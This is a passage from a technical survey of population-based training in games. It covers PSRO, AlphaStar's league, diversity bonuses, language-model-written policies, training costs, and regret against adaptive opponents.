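The table also shows that the equilibrium among the stored policies can be a poor one to deploy before the search ends. "Always paper" has an exploitability of 1, the same as "always rock". A player with both moves could instead choose rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and then no opponent could win more than a third of a point a round on average. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a set of policies by its least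 exploitable mixture. The exploitability of that mixture is the set's population exploitability, which here falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0 as the set grows.

### Policy-space response oracles

In a game such as StarCraft, nobody can search all policies for a best response. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep the double oracle loop but use reinforcement learning to train each response:

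1. Play the stored policies against each other to estimate the table of scores.
2. Choose a mixture σ over the stored policies.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from σ.
4. Add it to the set and return to step 1.

For a symmetric game, where both players have the same options, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, write the goal of the third step as

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\sigma}\,[\,u(\pi,\pi')\,]$$

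where u(π, π′) is the score of policy π against π′. While the new policy trains, the stored opponents and the mixture stay the same. This removes the moving target within each round, because the learner faces a fixed distribution of frozen opponents. The opponents change only between rounds, when a new policy joins the set.

Several older methods correspond to particular choices of σ. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a simple form of self-play. Equal weights give something close to fictitious play, and setting σ to the Nash equilibrium gives double oracle. Other versions use rankings such as α-rank.

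Double oracle's guarantee doesn't carry over to PSRO, because reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact best response. A better reply may exist even when training fails to find one. Karthikeyan and Pant also point out that a limited budget cuts short the training of each response, so the population fills up with under-trained policies. This may partly explain PSRO's uneven results in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues.

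### Prioritised sampling of opponents

As a population grows, the learner beats more and more of it almost every time, and those games teach it very little. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play. Learner A meets the frozen opponent B from a set 𝒞 with probability

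$$\frac{f(\mathbb{P}[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}} f(\mathbb{P}[A\text{ beats }C])}$$

The function f turns a win rate x into a weight. The default, f<sub>hard</sub>(x) = (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>, gives more weight to opponents that the learner loses to, and a larger p strengthens this effect. The alternative, f<sub>var</sub>(x) = x(1 − x), gives the most weight to evenly matched opponents, which suits a learner that would otherwise lose nearly every game.

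Suppose a learner beats three stored opponents 95%, 50% and 10% of the time. With f<sub>hard</sub> and p = 2, it would play them in 0.2%, 24% and 76% of its games. With f<sub>var</sub>, the shares would be 12%, 65% and 23%.

Prioritised sampling matters most when a large population contains a single dangerous opponent. Suppose a learner beats 899 opponents 90% of the time and always loses to the 900th. Equal sampling would give that opponent about 0.1% of the games, and the learner could keep losing to it with almost no effect on its average score. With f<sub>hard</sub> and p = 2, that opponent gets about 10% of the games. The method thus shifts the goal of training from a high average score towards a good score against the worst opponent.

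This also distinguishes it from PSRO with Nash weights, which drops any stored policy outside the equilibrium mixture from training. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes the aim as beating everyone in the population, not just a subset selected by game theory.

### AlphaStar's league

In 2019, DeepMind combined these ideas in AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player controls one of three races with different units and sees only part of the map. The game has many non-transitive strategies. Self-play starting from random moves would be unlikely to discover most of them, because even building air units and using them well takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps. So DeepMind first trained its networks to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games.

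The networks then trained in a league. Vinyals and colleagues assigned each one to one of three roles and regularly added frozen copies to the population:

| Role | Trains against | A copy joins the league | Returns to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players with prioritised sampling (50%), and past main exploiters or main players it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
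| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past copies if it wins too rarely | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All past players, with prioritised sampling | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. It doesn't need to play well against anyone else, and its own strategy may be easy to beat. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. Copies of the exploiters then become opponents for the main agents, which have to learn to beat them. Resetting the exploiters keeps them varied, since each new attempt starts from human-like play instead of building on the last exploit.

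The league had three main agents (one for each race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation AI chips, with 16,000 games running at once. The league accumulated almost 900 players over the course of training. All twelve agents used the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the computation went to the nine exploiters, which DeepMind never meant to deploy.

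Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed in smaller experiments with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They first compared ways of choosing opponents in a league of only main agents. Elo is a rating in which a larger gap between two players means the higher-rated one is more likely to win.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
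| All past players, equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past players, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current agents only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against current agents produced a strong player that lost more than half its games to some earlier version. Training only against past players largely prevented this forgetting but gave much weaker play. Training against both produced a strong player that largely avoided forgetting, and its rating was slightly higher than that of pure self-play.

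Adding main exploiters to this combination raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A second measure compared whole leagues, using each one's best mixture of players. The three leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62% respectively, so the exploiters improved the population even more clearly than they improved the main agents. The Elo test slightly favours the full league because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from an earlier full league run.

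Human data mattered more than any of this. Training without it produced an Elo of 149, compared with 936 for a network that had only imitated people. The league refined a wide range of human strategies, but these experiments don't show that it could have discovered such a range by itself.

In the full run, the main agents seem to have avoided the cycles common in self-play. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Main agents also improved over time against 17 held-out opponents, each trained to follow a chosen human strategy.

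AlphaStar reached the top Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so people had little chance to study it. Its high rank is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to exploit, and Vinyals and colleagues say that these games don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated matches.

Other groups had trouble repeating this with less hardware. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that training an exploiter for one period, at AlphaStar's number of steps, would have taken more than ten days and left the league with too few players. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agents, which trained continuously, and the gap grew over time. An exploiter that can't beat the main agent doesn't reveal weaknesses for further training to fix. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in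 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also identifies the extra computation as the main drawback of having three roles.

### When a more diverse population helps

Adding a policy improves a population only if it does something that mixtures of the stored policies can't. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that has rock and paper gains nothing from a policy that plays each half the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a mixture has only one best response, that policy is also the best response to every mixture close enough to it. If the opponent mixture changes only slightly from one round to the next, a whole round of training may therefore produce a policy that the population already has.

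Many versions of PSRO add a bonus for policies that differ from the stored ones, either in the actions they choose (behavioural diversity) or in their scores against a set of opponents (response diversity). If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, stone, with exactly the same results as rock, "always stone" and "always rock" would never choose the same action but would score the same against everyone. Conversely, two poker policies might differ in a single decision but get very different results against an opponent who often forces that decision.

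Researchers often measure response diversity by the size of the gamescape, the set of all score profiles that mixtures of the stored policies can produce. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) argues that this measure is misleading because enlarging the gamescape can produce a weaker population.

For example, suppose a set contains rock and paper, and we plot each move by its scores against those two. Rock lies at (0, −1), paper at (1, 0) and scissors at (−1, 1), so adding scissors creates a triangle with an area of 1.5. A made-up blunder that loses four points to rock and one point to paper or scissors lies at (−4, −1), and adding it instead creates a triangle with an area of 2. By this measure, the blunder adds more diversity than scissors, but it leaves the population exploitability at 1/3, whereas scissors would reduce it to 0. In practice the training objective also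 rewards winning, so a learner would be unlikely to choose a move this bad, but the diversity bonus would still favor it over scissors.

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* proposes PSD-PSRO, which instead tries to enlarge the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of the stored policies. Enlarging the hull can't raise the population exploitability, because every earlier mixture is still available, but it may not lower it. Adding stone to a set that already contains rock, for example, would enlarge the hull without making the set harder to exploit.

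Zhang and colleagues tested PSD-PSRO on Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards. The table gives the estimated population exploitability (lower is better) with and without the diversity bonus, for four ways of weighting the stored policies.

| Weighting | Without bonus, 19 million steps | With bonus, 19 million steps | Without bonus, 154 million steps | With bonus, 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
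| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| α-rank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Early in training, the average was worse with the bonus in all four cases. By the end, the bonus had clearly helped in two, while the differences for Nash and α-rank were within the variation between runs. The bonus may divert effort from winning at first and help only once the population has good responses to the most obvious strategies. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which trains several candidates and keeps the one that most reduces the estimated population exploitability, reached 0.046 on the same budget.

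### Letting a language model write the opponents

A PSRO population normally consists of neural networks, and each new one may need millions of games of training. In March 2026, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced this training with a language model that writes each policy as a Python program. Their method, code-space response oracles (CSRO), changes the loop as follows:

1. Play the stored programs against each other and compute the equilibrium mixture, as before.
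2. Give the language model the rules of the game and either the source code of the programs in the mixture or a description of how they play.
3. Ask it to write a program that beats the mixture.
4. Test the program in games and, in some versions, ask for improvements based on its score.
5. Add the program to the set and repeat.

Hennes and colleagues ran 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared three versions of the fourth step. The simplest accepts the first program. The second, linear refinement, asks for up to ten revisions while the program is losing. The third uses AlphaEvolve, which develops many variants in parallel and keeps modifying the best ones.

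The first test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws against 43 programs from past competitions, none of which took part in the training loop. The average score measures how well a method does across all 43 programs, and the worst result is its largest average loss to any one of them.

| Method | Average score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, linear refinement, with code of the top five opponents | 160 | 38 |
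| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| CSRO, first program, with descriptions of opponents | 130 | 67 |
| CSRO, first program, without information on opponents | 135 | 614 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |
| Language model choosing every move (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) | 193 | 67 |

Information about the opponents hardly affected the average but cut the worst loss from 614 points to 67. So the language model could already write programs that beat typical players, and seeing the opponents helped protect its programs against the strongest ones. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have started out strong because its training data included strategies for this well-known game. AlphaEvolve's low average fits the same pattern, because weak programs drop out of the equilibrium mixture and the loop then stops rewarding new programs for exploiting them.

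Results also depended on which opponents the prompt included. The equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, and a language model that sees only that program may write one that works only against it. When Hennes and colleagues used linear refinement and showed source code, the worst loss was 183 points with only the opponents above a minimum weight, but 38 with the top five. When they showed descriptions instead of code, the top five gave worse results than only those above the minimum weight.

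CSRO's large lead over PSRO in this game means little, because a player who chose moves at random would average about 0 and also beat the PSRO baseline on both measures. The second test, 100 hands of a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, used a stronger baseline. The AlphaEvolve version averaged 49 points against three test opponents, while an almost perfect equilibrium policy averaged 40. Playing against that equilibrium policy, the AlphaEvolve version lost 4 points and PSRO lost 58. Most of the AlphaEvolve version's advantage came from playing an opponent that always calls. The best program estimated how often its opponent would fold, and stopped bluffing against one that never did.

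The worst losses in both tests are lower bounds on exploitability, because Hennes and colleagues didn't search for a best response to the finished programs. An opponent with access to the code might win far more than the test opponents did. They also leave open whether the method can scale to games like StarCraft, where a description of the situation and the opponents' strategies may not fit in a prompt.

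## Why the training takes so long

Each round of a population method such as PSRO has two costs. The developer trains a new policy against the stored ones, then plays more games to measure how it scores against each of them. If both players share one set of policies, building a set of T policies takes about

$$T\,B+\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,K$$

games, where B is the number of games needed to train one best response and K is the number played between each pair of policies.

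Comparing 50 policies in pairs, with 1,000 games for each of the 1,225 pairs, takes about 1.2 million games. If each best response takes 10,000 games to train, training adds another 500,000. The comparisons need so many games because single results are noisy. If each game ends in +1 or −1 and the players are evenly matched, an average over 100 games is typically off by about 0.1, and an average over 1,000 games by about 0.03. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the training games but roughly quadruples the comparison games. In StarCraft, training takes more computation than the comparisons, because a single new policy can take billions of steps.

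B also depends on how much the learner has to relearn when its opponents change. In the first 1,000 rounds of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, the best response changes only 26 times, so a learner that starts from its previous response has nothing new to learn in nearly all the others. In double oracle, the learner has to find a response that is not yet in the set in every round until the last. Plain self-play changes the opponent at every update, and when the players cycle, they may keep relearning the same few strategies.

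Information left over from earlier training can also hinder learning. An optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the network's weights, usually keeps a running record of recent gradients. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that PSRO methods generally did better when this record was cleared at the start of each round, although most public implementations carry it over. As the population grows, the learner also needs more games to get the same amount of practice against each opponent. If 10,000 training games are divided evenly among ten opponents, the learner meets each one 1,000 times, but with 100 opponents it meets each only 100 times.

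### How many rounds fictitious play needs

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, but her proof guarantees only a slow rate. If each player has n moves, the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t<sup>−1/(2n−2)</sup>, which is t<sup>−1/4</sup> in rock-paper-scissors. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is 1/√t in every such game. Rock-paper-scissors seems to fit this. After 1,000 rounds, a best reply wins about 0.026 points a round, close to 1/√1,000, which is about 0.032.

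Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved the strong form of the conjecture in 2014. In their game, two players each name one of n numbers, and the first player wins a point from the second if the numbers match. Several numbers are often equally good replies, and fictitious play doesn't specify which one to choose. If the players make the worst possible choice at every tie, the error can shrink as slowly as t<sup>−1/n</sup>.

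The table shows how much the rate matters, ignoring constant factors:

| Rate | Rounds for an error of 0.1 | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| t<sup>−1/2</sup> | 100 | 10,000 |
| t<sup>−1/3</sup> | 1,000 | 1 million |
| t<sup>−1/10</sup> | 10 billion | 10<sup>20</sup> |

The ten billion rounds depend on how the players break ties. According to *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024), fictitious play converges at a polynomial rate in games of this type if the players break ties consistently, for example by always choosing the lowest number. Nothing in ordinary training favors the tie-breaking that prolongs it most. But convergence can be slower than Karlin conjectured even when ties are rare. In 2025 Yuanhao Wang published a game with ten moves per player in which the error shrinks no faster than t<sup>−1/3</sup>, although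 a tie occurs only in the first round. That rate is still far faster than t<sup>−1/10</sup>.

### How many rounds double oracle can need

Double oracle always finishes in a finite game, but Zhang and Sandholm proved that it can take exponentially many rounds. In their main example, two players each name a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. Equal numbers score 0. In the only equilibrium, both players name the largest number.

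Suppose both players start with 0 as their only stored policy:

1. The best response to 0 is 1, because it wins two points while every larger number wins one.
2. The equilibrium among the stored numbers 0 and 1 is to play 1, and the best response to that is 2.
3. The best response to 2 is 3, and so on until both players reach n − 1.

Until the end of training, the newest equilibrium always loses two points to the next number, so it is as exploitable after a million rounds as it was at the start.

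This game is a fair test despite having a million moves, because it has a short description. Each player writes their number in binary, one bit at a time, without seeing the other's bits. The game only has to track whether the two numbers are still equal, which one is ahead, and whether they could still end up differing by exactly one. For example, 1000 and 0111 (8 and 7) differ in every bit but are only one apart. A game with 20-bit numbers therefore needs only about 100 states, but double oracle takes about a million rounds if it starts from 0. If each player starts with a randomly chosen number, it still takes at least about 350,000 rounds on average.

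Changing how the method weights the stored policies doesn't shorten training. If the largest stored number is m, the best response to any mixture of stored numbers is at most m + 1. Fictitious play and every version of PSRO that trains exact best responses to such mixtures therefore raise the largest stored number by at most 1 with each response they add. Starting from a policy that chooses every bit at random would shorten training, because the best response to it is the largest number, which double oracle would then add in the first round.

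In this game, the equilibrium and the best response are unique in every round, so the result doesn't depend on how ties are broken. Zhang and Sandholm's results for simpler kinds of game need stronger assumptions. In one of these games, both players see the full state and the player with the larger number always wins a single point, so every larger number is an equally good response. Double oracle is slow there only if it always picks the next number up. If it picked a larger number at random, it would usually reach the top within a few dozen rounds.

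In games that form a tree, such as poker, one zero-sum example shows double oracle taking exponentially many rounds, but it assumes an unfavourable starting point and unfavourable choices between equilibria. The example leaves open whether double oracle can take that many rounds in such games without these assumptions. Two variants, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, are guaranteed to finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree of a game such as Stratego is enormous.

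Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for any rule that chooses the training mixture using only the scores among the stored policies, such as Nash weights, α-rank or equal weights. For any such rule and any N, there is a game with N policies in which the rule either never finds an equilibrium or has to add all N. A rule that also used the scores of policies not yet stored could solve such a game after adding only S + 2 policies, where S is the number of policies in the equilibrium. But collecting all those scores in a large game would defeat the purpose of keeping a small population.

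Both proofs use games designed to be difficult and don't show how common such games are. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice double oracle methods usually reach strong play in tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. So when PSRO takes a long time, the cause is more likely to be the work within each round than an exponential number of rounds.

### Sharing training games between players

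Standard PSRO plays a separate set of games to train each player's best response. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead collects one set of games in which all players follow their current mixtures, and uses it to train every player's new policy.

In tests on Leduc poker, PSRO used 10,000 training games per player per round, or 2 million over 100 rounds. The joint method used 1 million because its design has the two players share 10,000 games per round. With five players, the same change would cut the training games by 80%. It doesn't reduce the number of games needed to compare policies.

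The shared games mostly contain moves that the current policies make, but a best response may depend on moves they rarely or never try. In Kuhn poker, which is even smaller than Leduc poker, the shared games covered every situation and the method did almost as well as PSRO. In Leduc poker, it stopped improving at a higher exploitability than PSRO reached.

Bighashdel and colleagues tried several ways to fix this:

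- **Conservative updates:** The new policy may depart from the current mixture only where there is enough data. This helped, but the results were still much worse than PSRO's, even with the data threshold tuned in every round.
- **Random exploration:** Players choose a random move 10% of the time. This brought a moderate improvement.
- **Targeted exploration:** Half the time, each player follows the new policy that it is currently training. This came close to PSRO's accuracy with half the training games.
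- **Occasional separate training:** Every tenth round uses the standard method, and the others use targeted exploration. This matched PSRO with about 1.1 million training games.

Bighashdel and colleagues also proved a bound on the error that exploration can cause. If players explore with probability δ, payoffs span a range R, and each new policy is within ε of a best response to the exploring opponents, the final result is within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium. At the 50% setting that worked best, 2Rδ equals R, the most any player could gain by switching policies, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The evidence for that setting comes from experiments with three random seeds each. In three simulated continuous-control tasks, targeted exploration again performed about as well as PSRO, although they could only estimate exploitability there by training new opponents.

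### Skipping the comparison games

With more than two players, the comparisons grow much faster. If N players each have M policies, including one added in the latest round, the developer has to test every new combination. At K games per combination, that takes

$$\big(M^N-(M-1)^N\big)\,K$$

games. Liu and colleagues give the example of four players with ten policies each and 1,000 games per combination, which requires about 3.4 million games in a single round. Training a best response usually takes only about 10,000. With two players, the same formula gives 19,000 comparison games, so the number of players makes most of the difference.

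Simulation-free PSRO skips these games and uses results from training instead. A new policy already plays the stored opponents while it trains, so the developer can record its score against each one. Some existing methods also use these results to choose the next opponents. Anytime PSRO, for example, gives more weight to stored policies that have recently done well against the policy in training.

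The scores recorded during training are less accurate than those from separate comparison games, because the new policy was still improving and its early results understate how well it plays at the end. Liu and colleagues therefore use the scores mainly to decide which policy to discard. Their method keeps a limited number of policies, 30 in their experiments on Leduc poker and Goofspiel, so that each opponent gets enough training games.

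Liu and colleagues limit the number of stored policies. To choose which one to discard, they compute the equilibrium among the stored policies, set aside the policies it uses, and repeat with the rest. They then discard the policy with the least weight in the last group. Discarding the policy with the lowest average score could be a mistake, because a policy that loses to most others may be the only one that beats a dangerous opponent. In Leduc poker, exploitability was considerably higher when they discarded policies at random or set no limit on their number.

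In measured running time, standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as their method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The larger saving with three players fits the formula. The faster training did not reduce accuracy in these tests. The method was less exploitable than PSRO in both two-player games, and in the three-player game it also ranked higher in matches between methods.

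Liu and colleagues used different versions of their method in different games. They added a diversity bonus in Leduc poker and Anytime PSRO's opponent weighting in Goofspiel, because each addition helped in only one of the games. The best population size may also vary between games. At the end of training, PSRO normally calculates the final mixture from an accurate table of scores, whereas a simulation-free method has only a rough one.

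### Choosing better policies to add

A developer can also try to reduce the number of policies needed. Global PSRO, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, accepts more work per round in return for better additions:

1. Choose several mixtures of the stored policies, one by a standard rule and the others at random.
2. Train a single network to respond to all of them, giving it the mixture as an input.
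3. For each response, estimate how exploitable the population would be after adding it.
4. Add the response that gives the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained to exploit the resulting population.

Sharing one network avoids training every candidate separately. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, Global PSRO reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.160 after 38 million steps of play. The best of the standard PSRO versions, which used α-rank, needed 115 million steps to reach 0.162. Much of the improvement disappeared when Zhang and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead of using the estimates.

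The advantage depends on the game and the budget. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with Nash weights did slightly better, since the game is so small that a small population represents most of it. In Goofspiel after 19 million steps, NeuPL, an older method that also shares one network among its policies, reached 0.244 with α-rank weights, compared with 0.305 for Global PSRO. By 154 million steps, Global PSRO's figure was about a third of NeuPL's. All these comparisons count steps of play, which may not be proportional to computing time.

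Zhang and colleagues also proved that their approach is fast on the difficult games from their theorem. With exact best responses and enough random mixtures, the expected number of added policies approaches at most 2 + 2S, where S is the number of policies the equilibrium uses, so the limit is at most four if it uses only one. The equilibrium of Zhang and Sandholm's number game also uses a single policy, but the approach would still be slow there because every response to a mixture of stored numbers is at most one higher than the largest of them.

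### When self-play is cheap

Plain self-play avoids most of this work because it has no stored policies to compare and no separate best responses to train. Its main problem is the constant relearning, which damping can reduce. When such training works, it can take little computation, as two recent game programs show.

The first plays Stratego, where each player arranges 40 hidden pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which reached human-expert level but not the level of the best players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a stronger program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Its self-play took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and then training a network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces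 took four days on four chips. The price excludes the experiments needed to find a good design.

Ataraxos played 163 million self-play games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, at about one five-hundredth of the computing cost. So it needed fewer games, and each game also cost roughly 17 times less. Several choices contributed to this:

- **Damping that changes during training:** Ataraxos uses magnetic mirror descent's pull toward a reference policy, here one that picks a movable piece and a legal move at random. Both the pull and the size of the updates start large and shrink over time. Reducing the pull too slowly held back the program's skill. Reducing it too quickly brought fast early gains, but left play too predictable and often easy to exploit.
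- **Skipping uninformative moves:** The program learned only from moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each training iteration about 2.5 times faster and also improved the final result.
- **A fast simulator:** Sokota and colleagues wrote one that runs on the graphics chips themselves and aims for about 10 million board updates a second.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match lasted three weeks so that he could prepare between games, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. These conditions made the match a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games, but 20 games against one person are still a far weaker test than training an opponent to exploit the program. Ataraxos also searches ahead before each move, so the result doesn't measure self-play alone.

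The second program plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid, see only the area around their territory, and win by capturing the opponent's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained it for seven days on four graphics chips. It learned without human games, always played against its current self, and was rewarded only for winning. A random player almost never finds the opponent's base, so training began with the two bases close together and moved them apart as the program improved.

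During two months of public play, the program led all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its rated games. It won 189 of 256 games against one of the two strongest human players and 32 of 50 against the other. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier program that had relied on human games, extra rewards and a population of three models, losing the other game because of a connection failure.

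Straka and colleagues also trained the network only on the most informative moves. Keeping the top quarter doubled the number of iterations completed in 24 hours. They deployed a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 iterations. After early training, this average was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the newest weights. Averaging probably worked here because the weights came from one short stretch of training.

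AlphaStar's twelve learners used about 17,000 chip-days, compared with 112 for Ataraxos's self-play and 28 for the Generals.io program. The chips and games differ too much for an exact comparison, and StarCraft is far more complex than the other two games. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program also depended on playing enormous numbers of games quickly. The Generals.io simulator can process more than 40 million turns a second on one chip, about 4,900 times the peak speed of its predecessor on a 64-thread processor. Such a simulator can't speed up a human opponent or a program that someone else controls, so a program training against them has to learn from far fewer games.

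## Learning against an opponent one does not control

A developer who trains both players can freeze the opponent, restart it or bring back old versions of it, but cannot do this with a human opponent or someone else's program. The learner gets one long series of games in which its choices may change how the opponent plays later, and nobody can go back to find out what another policy would have led to. Theoretical results on how well any learning method could do in this position depend on what the learner is compared with and on how freely the opponent may react.

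### Two ways to measure regret

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study a Markov game that two players repeat for T episodes. In episode t, the learner uses policy π<sub>t</sub> and the opponent replies with the policy μ<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>t</sub>). The rule f<sub>t</sub> may use every policy the learner has played, including the current one, so this opponent can know the learner's action probabilities before it replies. If V(π, μ) is the learner's expected reward in an episode, its external regret is

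$$R(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\pi,\mu_t)-V(\pi_t,\mu_t)\big]$$

The alternative policy π here faces the replies that the opponent gave to the learner's actual policies. Policy regret uses the replies that the opponent would have given if the learner had played π from the start:

$$PR(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi))-V(\pi_t,\mu_t)\big]$$

The two are equal if the opponent ignores what the learner does. For both, the growth rate matters most. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, T, the learner's average shortfall per episode never disappears. If it grows as √T, playing 100 times as many episodes cuts the average shortfall to a tenth.

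### Tit-for-tat over 100 rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other 0. Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

Constant defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 in total. Tit-for-tat cooperated once and defected 99 times, and no fixed move would have earned more against that sequence, so the external regret is zero. But constant cooperation would have earned 300, because tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating. The policy regret is therefore at least 196. It is 198 if the comparison includes policies that switch moves, since cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last one earns 302.

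The table compares three learners with the best constant move:

| Learner | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Defects for 10 rounds, then cooperates | 281 | 179 | 19 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The two measures rank these learners in opposite orders. The second learner could defect for ten rounds, cooperate for ten, and then keep the better move. Its first cooperation, in round 11, earns nothing because tit-for-tat is still copying the defection in round 10, but each later one earns 3. A learner that judged cooperation by its first result would have given it up.

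*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game with all payoffs divided by five. If both players keep their external regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection, which earns each player 0.2 a round. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.6 a round, yet their external regret grows linearly.

### Opponents that defeat every learner

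Policy regret is the more meaningful measure here, but a learner cannot always keep it low. Nguyen-Tang and Arora first prove that for any learner there is an opponent with unlimited memory against which policy regret grows linearly. The learner has no information about the opponent when it chooses its first policy, so its most likely choice is the same whichever opponent it faces. The opponent in the proof responds only to this first choice. If the learner opens with its most likely policy, the opponent plays a harsh reply in every episode, and otherwise it plays a generous one. The learner opens with that policy with some fixed probability, and nothing it does later changes the opponent's reply. In that case its external regret is still zero, because no other policy would have done better against the harsh reply.

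A learner could make the trap less likely to work by choosing its opening at random from N policies. But if the opponent is generous only after the least likely opening, the trap still works with probability at least 1 − 1/N.

Grim trigger has the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates until the other player first defects, and then defects forever. A learner that starts with ten defections would lose little against tit-for-tat, but against grim trigger it can never restore cooperation.

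Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough if it may change its behaviour arbitrarily between episodes. Here, Nguyen-Tang and Arora use an opponent that does not react to the learner at all. The proof starts from a problem in which nature secretly picks one of L versions of a game before each episode, and the learner must find a policy that does well on average. An opponent that switches between L policies can reproduce these versions by controlling what happens after each move. Earlier work had shown that some such problems take an enormous number of episodes to learn. Since the average over random draws is this bad, at least one fixed sequence of the opponent's policies must be as bad too. With S states and A actions for the learner, the policy regret is at least of order

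$$\sqrt{T\,(SA/L)^{L}}$$

With 20 states, 20 versions, 20 steps and two actions for the learner, (SA/L)<sup>L</sup> is 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 100 million episodes.

Learning can remain hard even if the opponent follows one fixed rule and reacts only to the learner's current policy. The proof uses an opponent that gives a good reply to one secret policy and the same bad reply to all others. The game passes through the same states whatever the players do, and the learner earns a reward only at the last step and only if the opponent gives the good reply. Each failure therefore rules out only one policy, so regret grows linearly until the number of episodes is roughly the number of policies.

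In a game with 2 actions, 10 states and 10 steps, a deterministic policy specifies one action for each of the 100 combinations of state and step, so there are 2<sup>100</sup> such policies, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Trying each policy once, at a billion episodes a second, would take about 40 trillion years.

### Consistent opponents

The opponent in the last proof is hard to learn because its reply at one point in the game depends on what the learner would do everywhere else. Nguyen-Tang and Arora rule this out with a condition they call consistency. Suppose the opponent follows a fixed rule f that depends on the learner's last m policies, including the current one. It is consistent if, for any two sequences of learner policies, any state s and any step h,

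$$\pi^i_h(\cdot\mid s)=\nu^i_h(\cdot\mid s)\ \text{for all } i\le m\ \Longrightarrow\ f(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^m)_h(\cdot\mid s)=f(\nu^1,\dots,\nu^m)_h(\cdot\mid s)$$

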